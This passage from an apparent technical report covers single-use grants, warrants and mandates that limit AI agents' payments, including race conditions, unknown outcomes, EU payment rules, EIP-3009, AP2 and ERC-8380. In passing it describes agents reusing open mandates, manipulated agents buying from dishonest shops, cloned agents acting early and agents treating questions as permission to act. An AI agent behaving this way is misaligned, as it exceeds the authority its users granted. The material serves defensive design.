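        if digest(payment) is not grant.digest: refuse
        if the grant's time has run out: refuse
        if policies, evidence or context have changed: refuse
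        transfer the money
        grant.state = CONSUMED
    commit transaction
```

A refusal ends the transaction without changing anything. If A obtains the lock, B waits until A commits and then reads the grant's state as CONSUMED. The transaction must include both the transfer and the change of state, so that a crash cannot leave one done without the other.

AID-Guard uses a related method called compare-and-swap. The database changes the state only if it still has the expected value, and returns whether the change succeeded. When two requests arrive together, only one can make the change.

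Serial numbers and signatures do not replace this step, because both processes can accept the same grant if they share no record of its use. *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), an individual IETF Internet-Draft about spending limits for agents, calls a signed limit without such a record "replayable budget metadata".

Cancellation has to go through the same record. If the finance manager revokes the grant at the moment the agent redeems it, the outcome depends on which change the store makes first. A revocation has no effect until the store records it, and one that arrives after the payment cannot change a CONSUMED grant to REVOKED.

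Wu and colleagues take the requirement for an indivisible step from Fernandez's *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (2026). Fernandez argues that a better policy cannot close the gap between a decision and its effect, because the problem is the timing of the effect, not the content of the policy. The argument also applies to systems that refer difficult cases to a person. The gap is then between the person's answer and the action, so an approver's click needs the same treatment as an automatic decision.

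### What the tests covered

The test program consists of an adjudicator, a verifier and a grant store, all written in Python for one kind of money transfer. The researchers first tested 34 prepared inputs. Some were valid, and others had faults such as expired evidence or a payment outside the intent. For each input, they checked the decision, the main reason, the derivation and whether the verifier independently reached the same result. All 34 matched the expected outcome.

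An early version failed this comparison because the adjudicator and the verifier disagreed about whether an empty recipient field was a malformed input or a mismatch with the intent. Both would have refused the payment, but for different reasons, and the researchers changed the programs to agree. The two still share the code that puts data into a standard form and computes digests. If that code left out the recipient, both could accept a changed recipient.

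Another 15 checks covered the ERC and the lifecycle of the grant. They included tests with altered ERCs, an attempt to obtain a grant from a refusal, a changed policy version and a second redemption. All gave the specified results.

For the concurrency test, the researchers sent 32 simultaneous requests to redeem one grant and repeated this 100 times. Each time, exactly one request succeeded and the protected test effect occurred once. They also ran 100 races between a revocation and a redemption. Every race ended in one valid final state, and no effect occurred after a revocation.

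These results fit the design, since a single lock forces all the requests to take turns. However, they do not show whether 32 requests were enough to expose a faulty store. Repeating the test without the lock would make the results more informative. A fault that appeared in one race out of 200 would also have about a 60% chance of never appearing in 100 races.

The store keeps its grants in one program's memory, so the tests don't show what happens when the program restarts, several servers share a database, or staff restore an old backup. Moving from memory to a database can introduce the race condition that the lock prevents. In April 2026, Spring, which maintains a widely used framework for Java programs, disclosed that its database-backed service for one-time login tokens allowed one token to open several sessions. Its default in-memory service did not have the flaw.

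The protected effect was also part of the test program. A real payment often takes place in another company's system, where the lock on the grant does not apply. Tong and colleagues came closer to this with AID-Guard, which stores grants in a durable SQLite database and sends requests to Stripe, a payment company. All 210 Stripe trials had the outcomes specified in advance, and 30 races between confirming and cancelling a payment produced no duplicates. Because the two companies' databases cannot change in one step, AID-Guard first records the request as submitted. Revoking the grant after that point prevents further permissions but does not recall the payment. The tests used one trusted host and did not cover databases spread over several regions.

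EBL-Core has only one tested profile, for transfers. Transfers are among the easier actions to describe exactly because they have few fields and a clear result. A server change may depend on hundreds of settings, and a physical device may respond differently to the same command on a cold day. Wu and colleagues plan profiles for software deployment, data disclosure and device control, as well as implementations by other developers. They make no claims about speed.

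### A valid grant for the wrong payment

EBL-Core takes the intent object as given. Suppose the finance manager writes "pay Meyer's invoice", and the company has two suppliers called Meyer. If the software that creates the intent object picks the wrong one, every later check can succeed, because both suppliers are on the approved list, the account holds enough money, and the sink pays only once. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit with a similar example. Their profile can detect a change of recipient after the decision, but not a mistake in the original choice.

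False evidence can have the same result. The status VALID means a document satisfies the declared rules about its source, date and subject. If a fraudster has persuaded a clerk to change the supplier's account number on file, the supplier list is still genuine and current but contains the fraudster's account. Wu and colleagues state that EBL-Core cannot establish whether an evidence provider is honest or an approver was well informed.

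An agent may also infer an instruction that nobody gave. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, includes scenarios in which an agent treats a question, a comparison or a request for a draft as permission to act. If the manager asks "Could we pay this invoice before Friday?", an agent might turn the question into an intent object with a deadline.

In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue that no system should describe a user's intent as verified. A bank can check after a payment whether it stayed within the limit. There is no comparable check of what the user wanted, because nobody can observe it directly and later feedback depends partly on how things turned out. They would have systems give two separate results, a firm yes or no on whether the action followed the rules and an openly uncertain estimate of how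 well it matched the user's intent. They admit that the lack of a direct check on intent also makes this estimate hard to calibrate.

Their argument is strongest for open-ended requests such as organizing a trip. They are too pessimistic about the two Meyers, since the manager can usually say which one she meant and the purchase order can confirm it. Asking her before the payment would prevent this error unless she had confused the two suppliers herself.

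According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a system can let a model infer what the user wants, or let people state it through policies, approvals and limits. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) combines the two in a system that turns a request into a short-lived intent certificate, which narrows the tools and effects available to the agent. Even a mistaken certificate cannot give the agent more than its existing permissions allow. But the system keeps the agent within the user's actual request only if the certificate is sound, so one naming the wrong Meyer would still permit the wrong payment.

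A more specific remedy controls where each value comes from. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) requires the source of each protected field to be authorized to supply that field, so a log file that may supply a file path cannot also supply an approval. Under this rule, the invoice could supply the invoice number and amount, but the account number would have to come from the supplier file, as in the Tenuo example. A fraudulent change to that file would still redirect the payment, so a company might also require a call to the supplier, on a phone number it already had, before the first payment to a new account.

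A human approver needs to see the values that the sink will use. In AID-Guard, a language model may draft the list of actions, but the draft takes effect only after a trusted screen displays every field that affects the permission and the user signs the result. For the invoice, the screen should show the supplier's full name and account number from the company's records, since the agent's summary might include only "Meyer". Tong and colleagues make no claims about what the user really wants.

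Frequent requests wear approvers down, so Bhatia and Neuman suggest requiring more certainty when an action is harder to reverse. A company could let routine payments to known accounts proceed automatically and ask only about new recipients or transfers it could not easily recover.

Some intentions also extend over several actions. Bhatia and Neuman describe a user who asks an assistant to secure a rental apartment. The assistant pays the holding deposit, but the letting agency's agent then demands a full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly blocks this excessive request and stops the process, but the user loses the deposit and does not get the apartment. A separate warrant for the deposit would not have helped, because the user had approved exactly that payment.

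## The Action Evidence Boundary draft and actions with unknown outcomes

EBL-Core prevents half-finished payments by using up the grant and moving the money in one indivisible step. This works when one database holds both records, but many companies pay through an outside system. Suppose this company runs its own payment service, which checks and consumes warrants and then sends transfers to a bank over the internet. The service consumes the warrant for the 4,200-euro invoice, sends the transfer and loses its connection before the bank answers. It then has to determine whether the supplier received the money and whether it may retry.

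### Four places to crash

The service can consume the warrant before it contacts the bank or after the bank confirms the payment, and this order determines what state the warrant and payment can be in after a crash.

| When the service crashes | If it consumes the warrant first | If it pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Before it does anything | Warrant unused, supplier unpaid. A retry is safe. | Warrant unused, supplier unpaid. A retry is safe. |
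| Between consuming the warrant and sending the transfer | Warrant used, supplier unpaid. The payment is lost. | Cannot happen, because the warrant stays unused until the bank confirms. |
| After sending the transfer, before the bank replies | Warrant used. The bank has paid once or not at all. | Warrant unused. A retry may pay twice. |
| After the bank pays, before the service records the result | Warrant used, supplier paid. Only the record is missing. | Warrant unused, supplier paid. A retry pays twice. |

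If the service consumes the warrant first, the last three crashes look identical after a restart, because the service finds a used warrant and no result whether the transfer reached the bank an hour ago or was never sent.

Consuming the warrant before acting, and never acting on a used one, gives at-most-once execution, in which the action happens once or not at all. Paying first and retrying until the bank confirms gives at-least-once execution, in which the action eventually happens but may happen several times. A single-use warrant requires at-most-once execution. That suits a supplier payment, since an unpaid supplier will send a reminder, but one paid twice may be slow to return the extra 4,200 euros. It suits an emergency command to close a valve less well, because losing the command might do harm, while repeating it does none.

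If the warrants and the accounts are in the same database, a single transaction can update both, which removes the choice. The reply to the agent can still get lost, but the ledger records what happened. Separate databases can use two-phase commit, in which each database first guarantees that it can complete its part and a coordinator then signals both to go ahead. Each database has to keep its records locked between the two steps, and a bank has little reason to let a customer's server lock its accounts.

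### The steps before dispatch

*The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a fixed order of steps for a service that receives warrants, permits and approvals and has to decide whether to act. The Action Evidence Boundary (AEB) has no token format of its own and relies on formats defined elsewhere. Iman Schrock works at EMILIA Protocol, a company whose other drafts define formats for authorizing agents' actions. A separate draft on action graphs covers plans with many steps.

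| State | Condition for reaching it | For the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| VERIFIED | A document passes the checks of its own format | The warrant has a valid signature and has not expired |
| MATCH | The document describes the action about to happen | Account, amount and invoice number agree |
| SATISFIED | Every required role has a suitable document | The warrant and the managers' approvals are there |
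| AUTHORIZED | The company's own policy permits the action now | The supplier is still on the approved list |
| CONSUMED or RESERVED | A lasting record blocks any other use of the authority | The warrant counts as used |
| DISPATCH_PENDING | A lasting record of the intended action exists | The service has saved the transfer but not sent it |
| INVOKED | The action has gone out | The transfer is on its way to the bank |
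| EXECUTED, FAILED or INDETERMINATE | Evidence shows that the action happened, that it did not, or neither | The bank confirms, the bank rejects, or no reliable answer arrives |

Before the first check, the service builds its own description of the payment from facts it controls, then freezes that description. It must not simply copy the amount or digest from the agent's request. If it cannot determine a field that affects the payment, it must refuse.

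Verification and matching are separate because a genuine document may belong to another action. An attacker could attach a valid approval for one invoice to a request to pay a different one. The service compares the approval with the request using a Canonical Action Identifier, computed from the type of action and every field that could change its effect. The same payment may be written differently in two documents, for instance in euros and in cents, so the company must have fixed the conversion rule beforehand. The service refuses the request if a field is missing or ambiguous.

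The evidence step checks that each document can fill its role. A program's identity does not count as a manager's approval, and an automated policy decision cannot replace a named person. In Schrock's sample requirement, two different people must approve the action, and neither may start it or carry it out. A company can also restrict which sources may supply a value such as the payee.

Complete evidence still does not authorize the payment. The service makes its own decision under current policy, partly because a valid credential and a valid approval prove different things. A manager's key may be valid even though she never approved this invoice, or she may have approved it with a key the company has since cancelled.

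The service then consumes the warrant by marking its number as used in a store that all its servers share. The number must come from the warrant itself, because if it came from the message around the warrant, an agent could put the same warrant in a new message and use it again. Schrock requires a test in which the software wraps one authorization twice and checks that the number stays the same. For a spending limit, the service reserves the amount instead of using up the whole authority. If the store is unavailable or returns an unclear result, the service must refuse.

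Before sending any data to the bank, the service saves a DISPATCH_PENDING record with the payment's digest, an operation identifier and the bank system it is about to contact. This record makes one of the crashes in the table easier to recognize, because a used warrant without a pending record means the service never sent the transfer. If the service restarts and finds a pending record without a result, it must treat the outcome as unknown, even though it may have crashed just before sending.

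### Why an error message does not prove failure

Schrock counts a payment as EXECUTED only if the bank's authenticated answer, or other accepted evidence, matches the exact payment. He counts it as FAILED only if equally good evidence shows that the money did not move. A timeout, dropped connection, crash or unreadable reply is not enough evidence for either, so the outcome is INDETERMINATE.

Suppose the bank makes the transfer and confirms it in a format that the service's software cannot read. The software correctly reports an error in reading the reply, but that error doesn't show whether the money moved. A dropped connection also leaves the outcome unknown, because the service receives nothing whether the request was lost on the way to the bank or the confirmation was lost on the way back.

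The wording of the error matters because an agent that reads "payment failed" could reasonably request the payment again or look for another way to make it. "Outcome unknown, do not retry" would describe the situation correctly, but the service still has to refuse a second attempt if the agent ignores the message.

While the outcome is unknown, the warrant stays used, the service refuses to reuse the operation identifier, and any reserved money stays reserved. If 4,200 euros of the agent's 10,000 euro monthly budget is reserved, the agent can spend only the other 5,800 until someone finds out what happened to the reserved money.

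These rules govern the payment service, but a manager who sees an unpaid invoice could approve a new payment with a new warrant. That warrant would pass every check, and the supplier might be paid twice. The issuer therefore needs access to the list of unresolved payments.

### Asking the bank what happened

Schrock resolves an unknown outcome through authenticated reconciliation. The service queries the bank, or whichever system holds the authoritative record, about the original operation and verifies the source of the response. The response must match the operation identifier, the account, the amount and every other relevant field. It must also come from the right environment, since a payment in the bank's test system does not show that the supplier received real money.

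If the bank confirms the payment, the payment's state becomes EXECUTED. If the bank shows that it did not and will not pay, the state becomes FAILED. The warrant stays used in either case. A retry after a failure counts as a new action and goes through the steps again, so the agent needs another warrant to pay the invoice.

If the bank says it has no such payment, the outcome is harder to interpret, because the transfer may still be waiting in a queue. Schrock leaves the outcome INDETERMINATE when evidence is missing or out of date. The bank could settle the matter by cancelling the operation identifier, so that the transfer would be rejected if it arrived later.

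Authentication matters because a false report of failure can cause a second payment. Many services report results through webhooks, which are messages sent to a customer's web address. If the payment service accepted any message sent to this address, a dishonest supplier could falsely report that the transfer had failed and be paid again. Schrock therefore does not accept an unauthenticated webhook or the agent's own assurance as proof of the outcome.

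Reconciliation depends on a reliable record of what happened. A bank has one for payments, although the result is only as accurate as that record. The operator of a drone that lost its link during a strike may have no record to check. Schrock's reconciliation rules also set no deadline, so a payment can remain unresolved until the supplier complains and a person investigates.

### Retries that return the first result

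An idempotency key is often a quicker solution. This identifier lets the receiver recognize a repeated request and return the first result instead of acting again. *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a Biometric Update opinion piece by the product developer Vivek Vuppala, illustrates such a retry with a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks her company's AI assistant for permission to view a customer dashboard. The assistant shows her the exact request, and her confirmation authorizes it to submit that request once.

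The request system saves the submission, but its reply times out. When the assistant sends the identical request again, the system returns the original tracking number and does not create a second request. The retry is compatible with single use because Emily authorized one request and the system created only one. A request for another dashboard or a higher level of access would need a new confirmation from Emily.

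For the invoice, a key would work like this:

1. The payment service creates the key and saves it before contacting the bank.
2. It sends the transfer together with the key.
3. The bank moves the money and stores the key with the result, in one transaction.
4. If the same key arrives again, the bank returns the stored result.

The first step has to come before the first attempt, because a service that creates a new key for every retry triggers a new payment every time. The third step has to be a single transaction for the same reasons that redeeming a grant in EBL-Core does. The bank also has to compare the contents, so that nobody can reuse the key with a different account number. If the bank deletes keys after a day, a retry on the third day will look like a new payment.

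The receiver should look for the key before it checks whether the warrant is unused. If it checks the warrant first, a legitimate retry returns "already used", and the agent still cannot determine whether the payment went through.

Schrock requires an idempotency key if the provider supports one, but still forbids resending the action merely because the request timed out or the agent retried. The service must ask about the original payment instead. This is stricter than Vuppala's example, where one system both creates the access request and recognizes the repeat. A payment service usually cannot inspect the bank's code to see whether it handles keys correctly. If it does, resending the transfer with the same key would be safe and would often resolve the uncertainty within seconds. Schrock's ban seems unnecessarily strict for small payments to a bank whose key handling the company has tested.

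Biometric Update's piece includes such a test, in which a developer simulates a timeout after the system has saved the request but before the tracking number reaches the agent, then retries. Exactly one request should exist, and the retry should return its number. Vuppala also separates approval of Emily's access from her being able to open the dashboard. A missing licence might still stop her, so the assistant checks what the application will let her do. If it cannot check, it tells her that her access is unverified, which is equivalent to INDETERMINATE.

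### Das's execution-finality drafts

Sangam Das, an independent inventor in India with patents pending on the design, has published a long series of Internet-Drafts that focus on the moment before an action takes effect. In these drafts, a proposed action stays in a "Non-Effective State", where software can prepare and examine it but not carry it out. A protected component checks the action and issues a single-use execution handle, which is a kind of warrant. The "Finality Sink", as Das calls it, then makes its own check.

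*Execution Finality for Agentic AI* (Das, 2026) describes this last check most clearly. The sink reconstructs the operation from what is about to leave the system, including the tool, its arguments and the destination, rather than relying on the earlier description of the action. It then compares the result with the handle. *The Missing Protocol Layer for the Agentic Internet* (Das, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who gets approval to export a small set of data, then substitutes all the company's records and a different destination. The sink computes a new digest from the actual export and blocks it because the digest differs from the approved one.

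Schrock, by contrast, requires the service to freeze its description early and forbids it from rebuilding the action from the request later. Schrock is guarding against software that assembles a different payment after approval, while Das wants to catch a payment that someone has already swapped. A service can follow both rules if it sends only the frozen payment and compares the outgoing message with it just before dispatch.

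Das and Schrock also treat failed checks differently. Das allows the sink to destroy a handle after a mismatch, which stops an attacker from trying one variation after another, but an agent that makes a formatting mistake may then need a new approval. When Schrock's service issues a one-time challenge, it rejects malformed or unauthenticated answers without consuming the challenge, so a stranger cannot use it up with invalid answers.

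Das pays less attention to what happens after dispatch. His sink must refuse whenever a timeout or network failure prevents it from checking the authority. In his sample code, the sink can report only that it denied the action or that the action took effect. The code combines consumption and release in one indivisible step, which works if the sink controls a database commit or a hardware switch, but not if release means sending a request to another company.

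The test program in Das's *Computation Is Not Authority* (2026) does not achieve this indivisible step either. It consumes the authority before carrying out the effect, and Das explains that a crash in between could leave a real system in an ambiguous state. He recommends remedies such as a shared transaction, idempotency keys, two-phase commit or a record written before the action. Schrock's DISPATCH_PENDING provides such a record. Das's program rejects a second attempt with the code AUTHORITY_ALREADY_USED. After a lost reply, the agent would learn from this code that the authority had been used, but not whether the customer had received the refund.

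### Status and testing of the drafts

Individual Internet-Drafts carry no endorsement from the IETF. They expire after six months unless the author replaces them, and the IETF considers it inappropriate to cite them except as work in progress. The IETF's status page for the first version of Schrock's draft, dated 21 July 2026, listed no publication stream and no responsible area director, the official who would oversee the draft's progress. The sixth version followed on 31 August. Das published the third version of *Computation Is Not Authority* and the second version of *The Missing Protocol Layer for the Agentic Internet* in September.

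Das reports that his program passed all 58 of his own tests. In one, 100 simultaneous attempts to use one authority produced exactly one success. Another test made 32 simultaneous attempts on a version with a database on disk, and again exactly one succeeded. The complete check took a median of 0.39 milliseconds, without any network traffic or outside action. The tests he describes do not include a crash after the authority is consumed but before the action takes effect, which is where he expects trouble. He does not claim that the tests prove the design secure.

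EMILIA Protocol has an open-source implementation of AEB that covers one-time consumption, reservations and reconciliation. In the 3 August version of the draft, Schrock mentions tests against attacks but gives no results, and notes that the same team wrote the draft, the implementation and the tests. By the end of August, the draft also required anyone connecting another warrant format to AEB to test a timeout after the request has reached the provider, a blind retry, and a response that belongs to a different payment.

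## Payments approved one transaction at a time

Most of the agent systems described so far exist only as drafts and test programs, but banks in the European Union already have to protect online payments with a code that works once and for one payment, unless an exemption applies. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) sets this requirement as part of its standards for strong customer authentication, the check a bank makes before it accepts a customer's order. The rules cover companies as well as private customers, so they would apply to the 4,200-euro invoice if the company paid it through an ordinary online account.

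### A code for one amount and one payee

The bank must check at least two elements from a list of three: something only the customer knows, such as a password, something only the customer has, such as a phone, and something the customer is, such as the owner of a fingerprint. A successful check produces an authentication code. For an online payment, the code must also match the transaction, a requirement known as dynamic linking. The invoice payment would go like this:

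1. The finance manager enters the payment, and the bank shows her the amount and the payee.
2. She confirms it with her phone and her fingerprint.
3. The system generates a code that is specific to 4,200 euros and this supplier.
4. The bank compares the code with the payment it is about to make. If the amount or the payee has changed, the code is invalid.
5. The bank pays and never accepts the code again.

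The regulation does not prescribe a technology, so the code may be a one-time password, a digital signature or something similar. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the code need not come from the customer's device. It must be impossible to forge a code or derive a new one from an old one. After at most five failed attempts in a row, the bank must block further attempts, at least temporarily.

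This code is close to a warrant, with the bank as the sink, but its binding is looser because it covers the amount and payee without the invoice number. It therefore cannot be used to distinguish two invoices for 4,200 euros from the same payee. If the manager forgets she has paid and confirms the payment again, the bank generates a second code and pays again.

A company can also approve many payments together. The regulation requires the code for such a batch to match the total amount and the list of payees, but not each individual amount. A code that met only this requirement would remain valid if someone moved 1,000 euros from one supplier on the list to another. A separate rule requires the bank to protect the information it displays to the payer, which should prevent such a change if the display includes the individual amounts. One file might contain thousands of account numbers, according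 to a question submitted to the EBA about implementing the batch rule, so a manager is unlikely to read them all.

The check also works only if the agent does not control both elements. If a company gives its accounts agent the password and a signing key, the agent can generate a new code for any payment. Each code would work only once, but the agent would in practice have a standing permission. For the code to limit the agent, the manager has to confirm each payment the agent prepares.

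### Exemptions that keep standing permission

Banks may skip the check for several kinds of payment that the regulation treats as low risk, though they can always insist on it.

| Exemption | Main conditions | What someone with access can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Small online payment | Up to 30 euros, with earlier payments since the last check totalling at most 100 euros or numbering at most five | Make a few small payments to anyone |
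| Contactless payment in a shop | Up to 50 euros, with earlier payments totalling at most 150 euros or numbering at most five | Make a few small purchases |
| Trusted payee | The customer passed the check when adding the payee to a list | Pay that payee any amount, repeatedly |
| Recurring payment | The customer passed the check for the first payment, and the amount and payee stay the same | Repeat the same payment |
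| Payment that risk analysis rates as low risk | The amount is below a threshold, the bank's fraud rate is low and nothing looks unusual | Make payments that resemble the customer's usual ones |
| Dedicated corporate system | Regulators accept its security as equivalent | Whatever the system allows |

The trusted-payee exemption is like the capability for one supplier's account. Only the payer's balance, the bank's own limits and its fraud monitoring would restrict how much or how often an agent could pay that supplier. The exemption for small online payments is much tighter, because its counters keep the possible loss below 200 euros before the bank has to check again.

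The exemption for low-risk payments depends on the bank's fraud rate. A bank must report to its regulator as soon as its rate for a type of payment exceeds a reference value. If the rate stays too high for two quarters in a row, the bank loses the exemption for those payments until it has brought the rate down. A company could similarly require individual approval for a type of agent action once errors became too frequent, provided it had enough cases to measure an error rate.

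The corporate exemption matters most for the accounts agent. Many companies send payments to their bank through dedicated software, and an agent connected to an exempt system may never need a single-use code.

### What the new EU law changes

A new Payment Services Regulation will replace the current framework if the European Parliament approves it. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). Parliament is provisionally due to vote on 14 December 2026, and most provisions are expected to apply from late 2028 or 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026).

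The compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026), dated April, keeps dynamic linking for online payment orders but allows more standing permission for repeated transfers. The current exemption requires each payment in a series to be for the same amount, while the new text would let a bank make recurring transfers of different amounts at the payee's request. The payer and payee would first agree how often payments occur, how much they are and when the amount can vary, and the payer would pass the check once, when setting up the arrangement. An electricity company could then collect a different sum each month without a new approval. Payments that the payee starts without the payer's involvement remain outside the check.

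The current thresholds may also change. The EBA would have a year after the law enters into force to draft new exemptions, based on the level of fraud risk, the amount, how often the payment recurs, the payment channel and whether the payer is a consumer.

### Unlimited allowances on Ethereum

Ethereum, a public blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together), supports both standing and single-use permissions to spend the same money. A digital currency on Ethereum is usually a program called a token contract, which stores everyone's balance and moves money when it receives a valid instruction.

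Most of these contracts follow a standard called ERC-20, which lets an owner approve a spender, often another program, to withdraw up to a set amount, called the allowance. Eco, a company that works with such currencies, explains that the spender can withdraw money at any time until it reaches the limit. Users often set the limit so high that it is in practice infinite, so that they don't have to approve every purchase. The spender can then withdraw any money the owner has now or receives later.

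The Ethereum standard *ERC-3009* (also called EIP-3009) criticizes infinite allowances and offers an alternative. It also notes that attacks on allowances are easier because many contracts have code that can change after release. A user may approve a harmless contract, and its owner, or someone who has taken over the owner's account, may later replace the code with a version that empties the user's account. The standard gives no figure for losses.

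### One EIP-3009 transfer and its replay

EIP-3009 lets the owner sign one specific transfer instead. Eco lists several currencies that supported it by April 2026, including USDC and PayPal's PYUSD. Suppose the supplier accepts 4,200 USDC for the invoice. The manager's wallet signs these fields:

| Field | Value for the invoice |
|---|---|
| from | The company's account |
| to | The supplier's account |
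| value | 4,200,000,000, since USDC counts in millionths, as Circle, its issuer, explains |
| validAfter | 12:00 |
| validBefore | 12:05 |
| nonce | A random 32-byte number |

The signature covers the digest

digest = H(domain, from, to, value, validAfter, validBefore, nonce),

where H is a hash function, which computes the fingerprint, and the domain identifies the token contract and the blockchain. Without the domain, someone could reuse the signature on another network that runs a copy of the contract.

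At 12:01, someone submits the signed transfer. The contract checks that the time is within the window, that the account has not used the nonce before, and that its owner signed exactly these values. It then marks the nonce as used and moves the money. All of this happens in one transaction, so if the account holds too little money, the transfer fails and the nonce stays unused.

At 12:02, an attacker submits the same message. The signature is still genuine and the window is still open, but the contract finds the nonce in its record and rejects the message with the error "authorization is used". If the attacker changes the recipient or the nonce, the signature no longer matches. Two copies that arrive together cannot both succeed, because the blockchain puts all transactions in a single order. The record is public, so if a reply is lost, the company can check whether the nonce was used.

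As with Tenuo's proofs, a new random nonce would let the wallet pay the same invoice again. A company could prevent this by computing the nonce from the invoice number, since the contract checks only that the nonce is unused. It would need to do this in every system that pays from that account.

The basic function has no holder binding, so anyone who sees the message can submit it. This deliberately lets someone else pay the network's transaction fee, and the money still goes to the supplier. But it causes trouble when the transfer is only part of a larger operation. Suppose a program accepts a deposit and credits the customer in the same step. An attacker who sees the pending request can submit the transfer alone, so the money arrives but the program never credits the customer. EIP-3009 therefore includes a second function that works only if the payee submits the transfer.

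### AP2 mandates for shopping agents

The EU check is designed for payers who are there to confirm the payment. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also covers purchases that AI agents make while the user is away. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, AP2's main objects are signed mandates. A checkout mandate authorizes the purchase and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate authorizes the payment and goes to the parties that handle it, including the credential provider, which supplies the card or account details. Each kind can be open or closed, which determines how much freedom the agent has.

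If the user is present, the agent assembles an order and the merchant signs it. The user sees the final order on a trusted screen and signs the two closed mandates, which AP2 defines as mandates bound to a particular action. Ordinary code must run the screen, never a language model. The mandates contain a digest of the merchant's signed order, so they do not match an order with a different price or item. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how to use AP2 with an online shopping protocol, also requires the checkout mandate to include the merchant's signature, so that neither side can later present a different version of the order.

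If the user is away, the agent works from open mandates, which contain conditions instead of a finished order. The documentation's example is a user who wants to buy a pair of shoes once the price falls below 100 dollars. The open mandate includes the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the closed mandates itself, and the merchant and the credential provider check that the order meets the user's conditions.

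As with a Tenuo warrant, the user signs only the limits, and the agent creates the authorization for the specific purchase. An agent manipulated by a malicious web page could still buy a worse pair of shoes for 99 dollars from a dishonest shop, unless the user had also specified the model or the merchant.

An agent could also use an open mandate more than once. If two shops each offer the shoes for 90 dollars, both orders meet the conditions. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* therefore forbids the agent from presenting an open mandate again until it receives a signed rejection of the previous attempt. If no answer arrives, the agent has to stop, much as Schrock requires when the outcome of a payment is unknown.

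This rule is weak because it applies to the shopping agent, which the same specification treats as a potential attacker. An agent that ignored the rule could send one open mandate to both shops, which share no record of its use. The credential provider is better placed to stop the second purchase if it handles both requests and records which open mandates it has honoured.

| Object | Uses it allows | What enforces the limit |
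|---|---|---|
| EU authentication code | One | The bank's record |
| Trusted-payee entry at a bank | Any number | No limit on uses |
| ERC-20 allowance | Any number, up to the approved total | The token contract's count of what remains |
| EIP-3009 authorization | One | The token contract's record of nonces |
| Closed AP2 mandate | One order | The digest, together with the merchant's record of completed orders |
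| Open AP2 mandate | One accepted purchase | A rule the shopping agent has to follow |

AP2 can also use other payment systems. One of its code samples pays through x402, a protocol for automatic web payments. x402 payments rely on EIP-3009 authorizations, according to course material from Ava Labs, a blockchain company. The token contract accepts each authorization only once, whatever happens to the open mandate. A second purchase would need a second authorization, which the agent could obtain if it controlled the wallet.

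OpenAI and Stripe announced a competing scheme, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, on 29 September 2025. *Protocol Deep Dive* describes it as a direct connection between an AI assistant and a merchant's checkout, with payment through a Stripe object called a SharedPaymentToken. Whether a merchant could charge this token twice depends on the limits attached to it and on what Stripe records when the merchant uses it.

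### Cloned agents and ERC-8380

Holder binding may fail if an attacker copies an agent's entire memory, because the copy can include the agent's keys. *ERC-8380* (Fatonie, Firdani and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Ethereum standard for this situation. The draft was submitted in August 2026 and comes with a reference implementation and twenty tests.

In their design, a coordinating program decides on an action and creates a secret random-looking number, the salt. It publishes a commitment, a digest that ties the salt to the agent and the exact action, and sends the salt to the agent privately. To act, the agent produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it knows the salt without revealing it. The proof also exposes

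nullifier = H(tag, salt),

where the tag is a fixed label. Every copy of the agent has the same salt and therefore produces the same nullifier. A contract called the Guard checks the proof and the action, records the nullifier and carries out the action in a single call. A second attempt fails with the error CredentialAlreadySpent.

An earlier version had a separate function for using up the credential. In the public discussion, a participant called cedricbrown pointed out that a clone could use up the credential without making a payment, leaving the real agent unable to act. His tests reproduced the problem, and Fatonie and colleagues removed the function. A clone can now trigger the payment to the supplier too early, but it cannot redirect the money or waste the credential.

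The discussion also led to a correction in the formula. Fatonie and colleagues leave the blockchain's number out of the nullifier and have the Guard check the network separately. Including the number to tie the credential to one network would let a clone take the credential to a second network, where the nullifier would be different and therefore new.

ERC-8380 guarantees that an action happens at most once for each credential, but not that the honest agent performs it. A clone may act first because it does not have to wait for a language model to finish reasoning. Companies that need to prevent this have to keep the salt in protected hardware. The proposal also sets no limit on total spending, so a compromised agent that keeps receiving new credentials can use each of them once. When a second attempt to use a credential fails, the company learns that a copy of the agent may exist. If the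 coordinating program never issued the credential's index number, someone has cloned the agent. Otherwise, the program itself may be at fault.

### What payments have that other actions lack

These systems work partly because the component that holds the money can also record which authorizations have been used. The payer's bank checks the EU code, and the token contract checks the EIP-3009 nonce, so no one has to coordinate several independent records. A company that runs its own deployment service can create the same arrangement. This is harder to do for an agent that changes settings at five cloud providers, because all five would have to cooperate.

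Payments also have fewer fields than most server changes or device commands, so European lawmakers could protect much of what matters to a payer by fixing only the amount and the payee.

Even these two fields do not stop a customer from approving a payment to a fraudster. Part of the EU's answer is a name check, in which the bank compares the payee's name with the account number. The Paypers reports that banks in the euro area have had to offer it for euro transfers since October 2025, and the new law would extend it to all credit transfers. For the invoice with forged bank details, the check could warn the manager that the account belongs to someone other than the supplier. For software deployments, the service could similarly look up what a server is for before the approver confirms its replacement.

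Refunds limit the damage when the check fails. Under the new law, banks would have to refund unauthorized payments by the end of the next business day unless they had good reason to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer. Consumers defrauded by someone posing as their bank would also get a full refund if they promptly reported the fraud to the bank and the police. Victims of investment and romance scams would have no such right. Ethereum has no refund process of its own, so a mistaken EIP-3009 transfer comes back only if the recipient returns it.

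Lawmakers can accept standing permission for a 30-euro purchase partly because the payment can be refunded. The same reasoning applies to small changes that an agent can easily undo, but not to disclosing even a few customer records.

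## Signed plans that authorize many actions in a long task

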